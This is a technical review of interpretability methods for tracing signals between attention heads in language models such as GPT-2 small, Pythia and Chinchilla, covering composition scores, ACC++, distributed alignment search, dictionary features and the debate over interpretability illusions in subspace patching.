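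In GPT-2 small, 47% of head connections had a squared score at least two standard deviations above the level expected from random rotations, so being above chance is not a useful cutoff in a trained model. Wang instead compared each score with those of other connections of the same type (query, key or value) whose writer and reader were the same number of layers apart. The comparison used the median and a measure of spread that a few very strong connections can't distort. Limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5% left 1,051 of the 28,512 possible head-to-head edges.

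In this map, head 4.11 (L4H11 in Wang's notation) ranks first among the key-composition writers into the induction heads. To find larger groups, Wang divided the graph of selected edges into communities with more internal links than expected. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads and two of the three IOI name movers.

The next test measured how much this community contributes to copying. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The induction gain, which is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the repeat, was 12.40 nats for the unedited model. Wang replaced the outputs of sets of heads with their averages and compared each set with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

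| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number of heads | Induction gain lost | Median loss for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other community heads, excluding induction heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| The above 25 heads together | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The five induction heads account for much of the copying, but the rest of the community matters too. Removing only head 4.11 or only the other 24 heads has relatively little effect, whereas removing all 25 eliminates most of the gain. This suggests that several heads can substitute for 4.11. Removing all 25 also makes ordinary text harder to predict, but only by 0.51 nats per token.

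The difference was greater in GPT-2 medium, where the five induction heads accounted for 4.7% of the gain and a 47-head community for 93.4%. The results were less specific in other models. In GPT-Neo-125M, random sets of heads matched by layer destroyed almost as much of the gain as the community did. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, too many to narrow the search for a particular channel much.

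All these ablations remove whole heads. They support using weights to group heads that contribute to copying, but they don't test whether a particular edge or direction carries the information.

### Deleting two directions from the whole stream

Wang did test directions in a second experiment, which pooled the weights of the whole network. Wang calculated how strongly each head's query, key, value and output matrices, as well as the embeddings and unembedding, read or write each direction in the residual stream. Wang then added up these strengths, scaled so that every matrix contributed the same total, to rank the directions by how much the whole network uses them.

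From the top ten directions, Wang selected the two with the highest ratio of positional to token information, reasoning that induction depends on position. For GPT-2, Wang calculated this ratio using the model's positional embedding matrix. Pythia uses rotary encoding and has no such matrix, so Wang estimated one by running the model on random tokens. The selection for Pythia therefore relies on activations as well as weights. Wang then projected the two selected directions out of the stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

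Across six models, this deletion removed 82% to 96% of the induction gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. The comparison with other directions differed between two of the models.

| Two directions deleted | GPT-2 small: gain lost | GPT-2 small: rise in text loss | Pythia-2.8B: gain lost | Pythia-2.8B: rise in text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's selected directions | 92.3% | 1.6 nats | 85.9% | 9.7 nats |
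| Main directions of variation in activations | 87.4% | 7.0 nats | 78.0% | 7.2 nats |
| Main positional directions | 31.3% | 0.4 nats | 87.9% | 6.5 nats |
| Random directions | 0.2% | 0.1 nats | 0.2% | 0.0 nats |

The increase in loss on ordinary text is large. A rise of 1.3 nats divides the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 3.7. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of about 10.8 nats, so a rise of 9.7 nats leaves little of Pythia-2.8B's ability to predict text.

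The results for GPT-2 small are better evidence that the deletion specifically affects copying. It raised the loss on the first block of random tokens only from 12.56 to 12.84, but raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.25 to 11.89. However, it also raised the loss on ordinary text about three times as much as ablating the 30-head community did, even though that ablation removed slightly more of the induction gain.

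This intervention is also much broader than removing a channel between two heads. It deletes whatever any component has written in the two directions, so no later component can read that information. It identifies directions that copying needs, but it doesn't isolate a connection used only for copying.

### Why the score was noisy in one study and informative in another

Merullo and colleagues could not recover known IOI connections from the whole-head score, while Wang's ranking put head 4.11 first among the writers to the induction heads. The two findings concern different kinds of connection. Merullo and colleagues focused on query and value composition, where a few components stood out. Wang's most direct check was of key composition, where Merullo and colleagues found no outlier among 4.11's components.

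The weighted-average formula may explain both results. A narrow query channel can go undetected in the whole-head score, which averages it with stronger but irrelevant output directions. A key channel spread over many directions can raise that average even if no single component stands out. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

The studies also compared scores differently. Merullo and colleagues looked for known pairs among the raw scores, while Wang selected edges by comparing their scores with those of other connections of the same type and layer distance. Wang's comparison removes some score differences unrelated to the particular pair. However, Wang's functional tests covered only copying, so they don't establish that the whole-head score would recover the connection from 8.6 to 9.9.

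Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, give another reason for caution about the composition score. It gives more weight to directions with large gains, and preprocessing the weights can change it substantially. Suppose a writer and reader share the same two directions, but the writer has 90% of its squared gain on one direction and the reader has 80% on one. The score is 0.86 if they favour the same direction and 0.51 if they favour different ones, even though their subspaces are identical in both cases.

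Yamagiwa and colleagues use the projection kernel instead, which ignores the gains:

PK = tr(P_W P_R)

P_W and P_R are the orthogonal projections onto the writer's output subspace and the reader's read subspace. For two 64-dimensional subspaces, the result ranges from 0 when they are orthogonal to 64 when they are identical. In the two-direction example, it is 2 either way.

In GPT-2 small, the connections with the highest projection-kernel scores included those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the query of name mover 9.6 and from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. The two measures agreed well over all head pairs, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which a researcher would be most likely to investigate, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19.

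The projection kernel is useful for finding overlapping subspaces, but it ignores gains, so it counts a direction that the downstream component barely responds to as much as the one it responds to most strongly. Including gains gives more weight to connections that could have a large effect, but it may hide narrow ones.

The raw score may also be easier to interpret in small models. Elhage and colleagues used it on a two-layer attention-only model. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks key-composition scores as another two-layer model trains. In later stages, the heads that become induction heads score lower with first-layer heads outside the induction circuit. GPT-2 small has many more possible writers for each reader, and more ways for an irrelevant pair to score highly.

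### Possible and actual traffic

The weights determine what a reader would receive if the writer sent a particular signal, but they don't determine how often the writer sends it. In the formula for h, component k writes s_k(v_k · z)u_k. If the input z is orthogonal to v_k, the component writes nothing, however large its composition score. Attention also affects what the component writes, because it determines which token vectors enter z.

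For example, Merullo and colleagues searched all earlier heads for components that connect strongly to name mover 9.9, and 8.3.0, a component of head 8.3, scored highest. But removing it reduced the inhibition score on IOI prompts by less than 0.01, so it had almost no role in this measure of the task.

The researchers then looked for text on which 8.3 was active. It often attended to a word that could plausibly continue the sentence. After a verb such as "reading", it gave about 35% of its attention to a suitable noun such as "book", compared with about 5% when the noun didn't suit the verb. Adding a large multiple of the 8.3.0 output direction raised 9.9's attention to the same token from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect varied between examples. The connection may help with choosing relevant words, but these experiments don't establish this.

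Wang describes the map as showing potential connectivity rather than traffic, and the composition score makes a similar assumption mathematically. If the writer's input varied equally in every direction, with a covariance matrix equal to the identity, ‖RW‖² would be the average squared signal reaching the reader. Real inputs don't vary equally. If Σ is the matrix of their average squared values and products, the corresponding quantity is

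‖RW Σ^(1/2)‖²

With the same weights, a direction can therefore matter a little or a lot, depending on how often inputs use it. Calculating Σ requires activations from real text, and even then, the directions that carry a signal may differ from one prompt to another.

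## Finding the directions from activations or by training

If an attention head's output has the same value along a direction on every input, that direction carries no information about the text, even if the downstream component amplifies it. To find the directions that do carry information, researchers run the model and measure how its activations vary across inputs.

Suppose a writer's output varies independently along three orthogonal directions.

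| Direction | Standard deviation of the writer's output | Reader's gain | Standard deviation of what the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| e₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| e₃ | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A good method has to combine the reader's gain with the writer's variation. The direction e₂ accounts for 99.75% of the variance in what the reader receives, but ranking by gain alone puts e₁ first, and ranking by variation alone puts e₃ first.

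### The k directions that best preserve the reader's input

The following derivation is original to this reference. Let δ = h − h̄ be the deviation of the writer's output from its average over a set of texts, and let C be the covariance matrix of δ. The reader receives Rδ, whose covariance matrix is RCRᵀ. We want the k directions that preserve Rδ with the smallest mean squared error.

Principal component analysis of Rδ solves this problem. We take the k eigenvectors of RCRᵀ with the largest eigenvalues and make them the columns of a matrix A. The best approximation is then AAᵀRδ, and the share of the variance it preserves is

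(λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (sum of all eigenvalues)

If the eigenvalues are 40, 6, 2, 1 and 1, three directions preserve 96%.

These eigenvectors describe the reader's input, so we must convert them into directions in the residual stream. An eigenvector a corresponds to the stream direction Rᵀa, because a · Rδ = (Rᵀa) · δ. Projecting these k stream directions out of δ returns the k readings to their averages. It may also change the rest of the reader's input, because the stream directions for different eigenvectors need not be orthogonal. We can avoid this by subtracting R⁺AAᵀRδ from h, where R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R. This removes exactly AAᵀRδ from the reader's input, but the removal is oblique and can disturb other readers more than the projection does.

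If C is the identity matrix, the formula selects the directions that the reader amplifies most. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, as the composition score assumes, C equals W_OV W_OVᵀ and the formula gives the decomposition of RW_OV.

For a key, we may care more about the attention scores than about the key itself. If queries vary independently of δ, the mean squared change in the score is

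trace(Q W_K C W_Kᵀ)

where Q is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q. We can therefore use Q^(1/2) W_K as the read matrix, which gives more weight to the parts of the key that real queries use. Since the softmax ignores a constant shift, it also makes sense to subtract the average over positions within each prompt before computing C.

The directions depend on the texts used to find them. On ordinary prose, most of the variance might come from something irrelevant to the task, such as punctuation. Prompts that differ only in the information of interest avoid this problem, though the resulting directions may not matter on other texts. A direction with little variance can also have a large effect, because a small change in a score can redirect attention when two positions are nearly tied.

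### Three dimensions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used a similar analysis to study how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions when it has to reply with a letter. Chinchilla is a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind released in 2022. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored close to chance on this task.

The researchers focused on a group of "correct letter" heads. These heads attend from the last token of the prompt to the label of the right answer (A, B, C or D) and raise that letter's logit. An earlier head, L24 H18, attends to the text of the right answer and supplies information that the correct letter heads use in their queries.

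They ran 1,024 questions and stored each head's query at the last token and its keys at the four labels. They split every query and key into its average and a deviation:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q_δ · k̄ + q̄ · k_δ + q_δ · k_δ

Only the last term contained significant information about which label was right. The researchers therefore applied singular value decomposition to the deviations of queries and keys together, and kept three of the 128 dimensions, which captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variance.

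They first tested the reduction by comparing the heads' direct effects on the logits with and without it, and found no substantial difference. They then took the three-dimensional queries and keys from one question, computed the attention pattern these produced at the last token, and patched it into a run on another question. This shifted the model towards the first question's answer as much as a patch made with all 128 dimensions did. The discarded 20% to 35% of the variance therefore made little difference to this task.

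The number of directions, three, depends partly on the number of answer options. Four cluster centres span at most three dimensions once their mean is subtracted, so three directions are enough for any head that only has to separate four labels. In L40 H62, the head with the largest direct effect, the keys for the four labels form a tetrahedron. A question with ten options might need more directions.

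Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the subspace represented "Nth item in a list" and changed the prompts to test this. Changing the punctuation between options or dropping the opening sentence made no significant difference. With random capital letters as labels, the three-dimensional attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly even without an intervention, and these heads did not seem to contribute.

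The altered queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were closer to the average. The subspace therefore seems to contain a general signal for position in a list and another specific to the letters A to D.

This analysis defines the subspace by the reader but combines all writers' contributions to the reader's query. Isolating the channel from L24 H18 would take another step, such as using W_Qᵀ to convert the three directions into residual stream directions and projecting that head's output onto them.

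### Decomposing a single attention score

Principal component analysis gives one set of directions for a whole set of prompts. In their 2024 work on sparse attention decomposition, Franco and Crovella choose directions separately for each attention decision. They decompose the query-key matrix as W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, so the score between positions i and j is a sum of 64 terms in GPT-2 small:

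s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

A term is large only when the stream at position i has a sizeable component along u_k and the stream at position j has one along v_k. Franco and Crovella hypothesize that a few terms account for most of the score whenever a head detects something low-dimensional in its inputs.

The method sets aside the largest possible group of terms whose sum is zero or less, and keeps the rest. If the terms are 12, 7, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the last four sum to zero, so it keeps 12 and 7, which add up to the whole score of 19. In practice it kept few of the 64 terms, often two or three. It also kept few terms on web text unrelated to the IOI task.

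The number of terms used differed between heads in ways that fit their roles. Previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one, and S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, presumably because it has to compare whole tokens. These counts describe what a head reads to decide where to attend, so they are compatible with Merullo and colleagues' failure to find a single dominant component in what 4.11 writes to induction head 5.5.

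Next, Franco and Crovella estimate how much each earlier head contributes. For a writer with output h at the query position, the contribution is

Σ_{k in S} √σ_k (u_k · h)

where S is the set of terms kept. At the key position, v_k replaces u_k. The square root divides each term's gain equally between the two sides.

Keeping only a few directions made the known connections easier to see. With all 64, many earlier heads appeared to contribute to the query of name mover 9.9, and the S-inhibition heads did not stand out. With only the selected directions, S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out clearly, and 7.3 and 7.9 were also visible.

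They then traced connections backwards from the three name movers on 256 prompts. At each step, they kept the smallest set of heads that supplied at least 70% of the total contribution. The most frequent connections involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known IOI heads that this kind of trace could reach. Removing the signal on almost any connection they tested made the model worse at the task, and adding a second copy made it better.

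The method ignores MLPs as writers and discards negative terms, even large ones. Franco and Crovella observed that strong negative terms help determine when a head does not attend to a position, so the method could miss a channel that suppresses attention.

### The smallest set of writers and the smallest subspace

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) developed this approach into attention-causal communication (ACC). Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes the problem as finding, for a head that attends from one position to another, the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace.

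There are infinitely many subspaces to search, so ACC considers only those spanned by singular vectors of the head's query-key matrix. The softmax is another difficulty, because its nonlinearity makes it hard to divide an attention weight among writers. ACC replaces it with a linear function called relative attention:

c_ij = s_ij − (1/(i − 1)) Σ_{m ≤ i, m ≠ j} s_im

ACC starts from the score for position j minus the average score of the other positions available to the head. This difference is linear, so it divides exactly among singular directions and writers. ACC takes the smallest set of singular directions whose terms add up to the difference. Within the subspace they span, it then takes the smallest set of writers whose contributions add up to the difference.

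Relative attention is positive whenever position j receives more than an equal share of the attention, 1/i, but it can also be positive when the position receives less. For example, if three positions have scores of 1, 5 and −10, the first has a relative attention of 1 − (−2.5) = 3.5, but the softmax gives it only 1.8% of the attention. Lowering the third score from −10 to −20 would raise the relative attention to 8.5 while leaving the attention weights almost unchanged. A linear measure can therefore overstate contributions that barely affect the attention weights.

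The subspaces ACC found were small, and intervening on them changed the models' performance. ACC also found signals behind attention sinks, the tendency of heads to attend to the first token when they have little to add to the output. The 2024 experiments had excluded attention to the first token. On IOI prompts, these signals appeared at the attended positions in GPT-2 small and at the attending position in Gemma-2 2B.

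### ACC++: one writer and one direction at a time

Franco and colleagues refined ACC into ACC++, which they published in February 2026. It uses one forward pass and works as follows.

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions, and decide whether to look for signals in the query or in the keys.
2. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of one writer and one direction is a candidate signal.
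4. Score each candidate by its contribution to the attention weight.
5. Remove candidates in order, starting with the highest score. Recompute the softmax after each removal and stop when the attention weight falls below a threshold.

For a layer-9 head in GPT-2 small, the possible writers are the 108 earlier heads, 9 earlier MLPs and the embedding. With 64 directions for each writer, there are 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidate pairs of writer and direction. ACC selects writers and directions separately, so if it chooses two of each, it removes all four combinations. ACC++ can remove one direction from one writer and a different direction from the other.

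The scores in step 4 come from integrated gradients, a method that adds up a function's gradient as its input grows from zero to its actual value. Let c_m be a candidate's contribution to the score of position m, after division by the usual constant. Its effect on the attention to position j is

∫₀¹ p_j(t) (c_j − Σ_m c_m p_m(t)) dt

where p(t) is the softmax of all the scores multiplied by t. The integrand has the same form as the earlier approximation for a small change in an attention weight, so a candidate that raises every score equally gets zero. All the candidates' values together add up to A_ij − 1/i, the amount by which the attention exceeds an equal share.

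ACC++ calculates this ranking only once, so step 5 doesn't necessarily find the smallest set. The stopping point is also a judgement. For IOI, Franco and colleagues used a threshold of 2.5/i, which is about 0.16 for the sixteenth token. They based this choice on the distribution of attention weights. A lower threshold gives a larger set of signals.

Applying the procedure repeatedly produces a graph of components and the signals between them. The table gives average sizes for three tasks. In the pronoun task, the model chooses between "he" and "she", and in the greater-than task it completes a range of years with a later year.

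| Task | Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
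| Greater-than | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

Most ACC++ signals used a single singular direction. ACC++'s smaller graphs matched reference circuits about as well as ACC's did, which suggests that many of the connections it dropped were unnecessary.

ACC++ keeps removing signals until attention falls, so the fall isn't independent evidence that it found the right signals. The effect on the model's answers is a better test. On IOI, removing or strengthening the selected signals changed performance substantially, but doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects. The edited stream vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals, so a large disturbance to the stream is unlikely to explain the result.

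ACC++ includes MLPs as writers, but it can't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. When one head affects another through an MLP, the traced path therefore stops at the MLP.

### Signals that change with the prompt

Choosing directions for each prompt shows how much a channel can vary within one task. Franco and colleagues compared IOI prompts that named the correct person first ("When Mary and John…") with those that named the repeated person first ("When John and Mary…"). The circuits formed one cluster for each name order in GPT-2 small, but clustered by the wording of the sentence in Pythia-160M.

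Name mover 9.9 worked in both of GPT-2's clusters, but the combined signals reaching its query in the two clusters had a negative cosine similarity. When the correct name came second, four heads marked it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the last token. When the correct name came first, 9.9 used more general cues about sentence structure.

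A language model wrote these descriptions from texts where each signal was strong. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fitted those texts better than random ones. This was true of 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

In projected ablation, a direction selected from prompts with one name order might miss the signal in prompts with the other order. Averaging the two signals could be worse, because vectors that point in partly opposite directions partly cancel.

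### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, uses gradient descent to find a subspace. It requires a hypothesis about a variable the model uses and how the answer should change when that variable changes. Franco and Crovella contrast DAS with their own approach, which takes a basis directly from a head's weights.

The position signal from the S-inhibition heads is an example. We can use a base prompt that repeats the second name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a source prompt that has two other names and repeats the first. If we transfer only the position signal from source to base, the model should avoid the name in the first position and answer "John".

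Let h_b and h_s be the heads' combined outputs on the base and source prompts. DAS looks for a matrix V with k orthonormal columns and replaces the base output with

h′ = h_b + VVᵀ(h_s − h_b)

This swaps the part inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. The model then runs to the end, and the loss is

L(V) = −E[log p(y* | base prompt, h′)]

where y* is the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the swap, here "John". The average is over many pairs of prompts. Training changes only V and leaves the model's weights fixed. In practice, researchers often train a full rotation of the activation space and use its first k directions as V.

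After training, researchers measure how often the swap produces y* on new pairs. A high score shows that the subspace can control the answer in the predicted way. But the training objective rewards control of the output by any means, so the trained subspace's effect may be inflated.

In ordinary DAS, any later component can respond to h′ and help lower the loss, so the subspace isn't tied to one reader. We can tie it to a reader by making the swap only at that reader's input and requiring V to lie in the read subspace. If B is an orthonormal basis of that subspace, we set V = BU and train only U. For a query in GPT-2 small, U has 64 rows, compared with 768 for V, so there are also fewer parameters to fit.

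Another option is to find a subspace first and then look for its readers. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) starts with subspaces spanned by singular vectors that earlier experiments had linked to a model's answers. It then projects each head's query weights onto a subspace and uses the norm of the projection to measure how strongly they read from it. Heads in later layers aligned best with the subspace used to locate the answer. In a similar test on value weights, later heads also aligned best with the subspace containing the answer itself. These scores identify possible readers but, like a composition score, don't measure how much of the signal each reader uses.

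### Dictionary features between heads

Researchers can also describe a channel with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h = b + Σ_a f_a d_a + ε

Here d_a is a feature's direction, f_a is how active the feature is on this input, b is a constant and ε is the error. Most of the f_a are zero on any one input. The dictionary can contain many more directions than the stream has dimensions, in which case the directions can't all be orthogonal.

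Because a later head reads linearly, each feature's effect on its query is simply f_a W_Q d_a, if we hold the layer-normalisation divisor fixed. The same formula gives its effect on a key or value, with W_K or W_V in place of W_Q. To explain an attention score, we also need features for the other position. If a feature with direction e_b has activation g_b there, the pair contributes

f_a g_b (d_aᵀ W_QK e_b)

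to the score before the usual division by a constant. Suppose a feature in an S-inhibition head's output has activation 2 and means "avoid the second name". It might have a product of −0.8 with a second-name feature and +0.3 with a first-name feature, both with activation 1.5. It then lowers the second name's score by 2.4 and raises the first name's by 0.9. The difference of 3.3 shifts attention towards the first name.

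Attribution graphs represent a model's forward pass as a network of interpretable causes. Anthropic's earlier graphs broke down the computation inside MLPs but not inside attention layers. Anthropic (2025) added a decomposition of attention.

Dictionary features can make a channel easier to describe. In one evaluation, automated descriptions of autoencoder features had a median accuracy of 0.76. The same kind of evaluation gave 0.60 to 0.70 for ACC++ signals in the three models that Franco and colleagues tested. They also list drawbacks of autoencoder features, which can differ between training runs and depend on activations alone.

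The second drawback can hide a channel, because ordinary training minimises the error in h. A direction with little variance may therefore end up in ε even if a particular reader amplifies it strongly. Measuring the size of Rε would reveal this. Minimising the average of ‖Rε‖² instead would fit the dictionary to one reader, as the earlier derivation does for orthogonal directions.

A feature can be removed by subtracting f_a d_a, which is what the dictionary attributes to it, or by projecting out d_a, which also removes the parts of other features that lie along d_a. If another feature has activation 4 and its direction has a cosine of 0.5 with d_a, the projection removes an extra 2 units along d_a.

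### How the methods compare

| Method | Data needed | Dependence on the prompt | Does the reader define the subspace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-weighted choice | A set of relevant texts | One subspace for the whole set | Yes, together with the writer's variation |
| Lieberum and colleagues' reduction | 1,024 questions | One subspace for the task | Yes, with all writers combined |
| Sparse attention decomposition | One forward pass on a prompt | New directions for each attention decision | Yes, through its query-key matrix |
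| ACC++ | One forward pass, plus a threshold | New writer-direction pairs for each attention decision | Yes, through its query-key matrix |
| Distributed alignment search | Prompt pairs with predicted answers | One subspace for the training task | Only if we restrict it |
| Dictionary features | A large body of text for training | Fixed dictionary, but different features are active | Only if training takes the reader into account |

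The decompositions of attention scores apply only to queries and keys. For a value, an MLP neuron or a difference between logits, a researcher can use the data-weighted choice, DAS or dictionary features. DAS is the only method in the table that requires the researcher to know in advance how the answer should change.

Directions chosen separately for each prompt can sometimes be combined into a shared subspace. For head 9.9, Franco and Crovella kept the 12 singular directions that appeared in at least 100 of its strong attention decisions. When they projected each token onto the key-side directions, the projections were clearly longer on average for names than for other words, so the shared subspace captured something 9.9 uses on many prompts. The subspace was less specific than the signal in any one decision, because both names in an IOI prompt have large projections and the head has to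 attend to one more than the other.

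## Whether the measured effect belongs to the network

If removing one direction from a head's output lowers the logit difference, the model may use that direction, or the intervention may have created an effect that the unedited network never produces. The risk of creating such an effect is greatest for directions trained to change the output, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). Researchers disagree about how to recognise these effects and whether to call them illusions.

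### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note that a direction can pass a patching test only if its activation differs between the two prompts and changing that activation can change the output. These two properties can come from unrelated sources. The direction can combine a disconnected direction c, which varies with the input but has no effect on later components, with a dormant direction m, which later components read but which hardly varies on real inputs.

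Patching along c or m alone has no effect, but patching along (c + m)/√2 does, because the difference between the prompts along c sets the size of the patch, and the patch moves the activation equally far along c and m. Makelov and colleagues prove that this equal mixture produces the largest movement along m.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal. With x = 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0, 1). Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 changes it to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 5, as it would if the input were 5, although the third entry is still 1.

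### The same problem in ablation

Makelov and colleagues studied swaps between prompts, but removing a projection can go wrong in the same way. Let c and m be orthogonal vectors of length one, and suppose that the writer's output deviates from its average by 2c. The projection of 2c onto (c + m)/√2 is c + m. A mean-preserving ablation of that direction therefore leaves

2c − (c + m) = c − m

A component that reads m now receives −1 instead of 0. Mean-ablating the whole head would remove 2c and leave that component's input at 0, so the narrower ablation has an effect that the wider one lacks. Checking the length of the edited vector would not reveal the problem, because the deviation shrinks from 2 to about 1.41.

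Choosing directions inside the read subspace reduces this risk. If the downstream component doesn't read c, then c is orthogonal to the read subspace, and so to any direction v chosen from it. The amount removed along v then depends only on the part of the output that the component reads. This matters for attention heads because a query doesn't read most of the stream's dimensions, so the output can vary in many ways that don't affect the query.

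Some risk remains because a reader may respond only weakly to a direction in its read subspace. Suppose its gain is 0.01 along a and 1 along b. When the writer's output deviates by 2a, the reader receives only 0.02. Removing the projection onto (a + b)/√2 leaves a − b, which gives readings of 0.01 along a and −1 along b. This is almost the same result as if the reader did not read a at all. Franco and colleagues found that the gains within a query or key matrix differ by a factor of less than 1,000, which still allows the hundredfold gap in this example.

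Removing singular vectors of the read matrix R avoids mixing strong and weak gains. Each right singular vector feeds a separate direction in the reader's input, so removing one returns the input along that direction to its average and leaves the other directions unchanged. This guarantee holds only for the reader that defined R. If the researcher subtracts the projection at the writer's output, another reader may receive a signal that the writer never produces.

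### The illusion in the indirect-object circuit

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The layer-8 MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position signal, and the name movers, which read it. But Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

The researchers used DAS to train one direction in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They calculated a third, without training on the model's answers, as the change to the stream that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. They then patched each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. The test prompts used names, objects, places and templates that did not appear in training.

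The fractional decrease in logit difference, 1 − LD_patched / LD_original, measures the patch's effect. It is 0% if the patch does nothing and above 100% if the wrong name has the higher logit on average after patching. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

| What the patch replaces | Decrease in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
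| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Attention direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers' queries read | 106.5% | 40.6% |

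Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name, but patching one trained direction inside it removed nearly half of that preference. The MLP's output matrix reduces 3,072 hidden entries to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations cannot affect its output. When the researchers removed the part of the trained direction that lies in these disconnected dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. The remaining part hardly distinguished the two name orders on unedited prompts, as expected if the effect is an illusion.

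The two directions in the residual stream passed the same test, with 91% and 98% of their length in the subspace that the name movers' queries read, compared with about 50% for a random direction. Their cosine similarity is 0.78, even though one came from training on the model's answers and the other from attention scores. The S-inhibition heads write to the trained direction, which further supports its role in the circuit. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because it collects all the updates at a position, so no earlier component's signal can bypass the patch.

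A wider subspace did not prevent the illusion. With 100 trained directions in the MLP, the decrease was 62%. A similar pattern appeared in factual recall, where patching one direction in an MLP made a model give a false answer, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part eliminated the effect.

### Cancelling signals as an alternative explanation

The MLP could instead contain two real signals about name order that cancel each other. Patching the whole MLP would change both signals and leave the output unchanged, but patching one direction would change one without the other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation fits their measurements, and that nobody has a settled definition of the true mechanism.

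They consider it less likely, partly because of an experiment with random weights. They trained a direction inside a random MLP whose output had the same size as the real MLP's. Patching that direction changed the random MLP's output, and they added this change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the direction in the real MLP had. The effect therefore does not require an MLP that has learned anything about the task.

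They argue that such directions should be common. Information about name order passes from the residual stream into any MLP along the way, and some of it will end up in disconnected directions. The output matrix can write in any direction of the stream, so the MLP will also have a dormant direction that can imitate the signal. It would be a surprising coincidence if every such MLP contained two strong signals that cancel almost perfectly.

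### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that a direction can represent something the network uses and still have a disconnected part, which later weights ignore. A network's inputs produce only some of the possible activations, and these need not be orthogonal to the directions that later weights ignore. Ordinary activation patching also changes disconnected parts of the state, and researchers do not usually call its effects illusory.

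They apply the test to the third entry of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier of the signal. The output depends on the hidden vector only through its dot product with (0, 2, 1), so the third entry's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching the full direction from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output by 4, but patching only the connected part changes it by 0.8. The genuine direction therefore loses 80% of its effect and appears illusory.

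That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace that this part spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but here rescaling removes the discrepancy, and the output again changes by 4. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same connected part after rescaling, so it also passes the test. The toy network therefore shows that the rescaled test can fail to distinguish genuine directions from illusory ones, but not that it rejects genuine ones.

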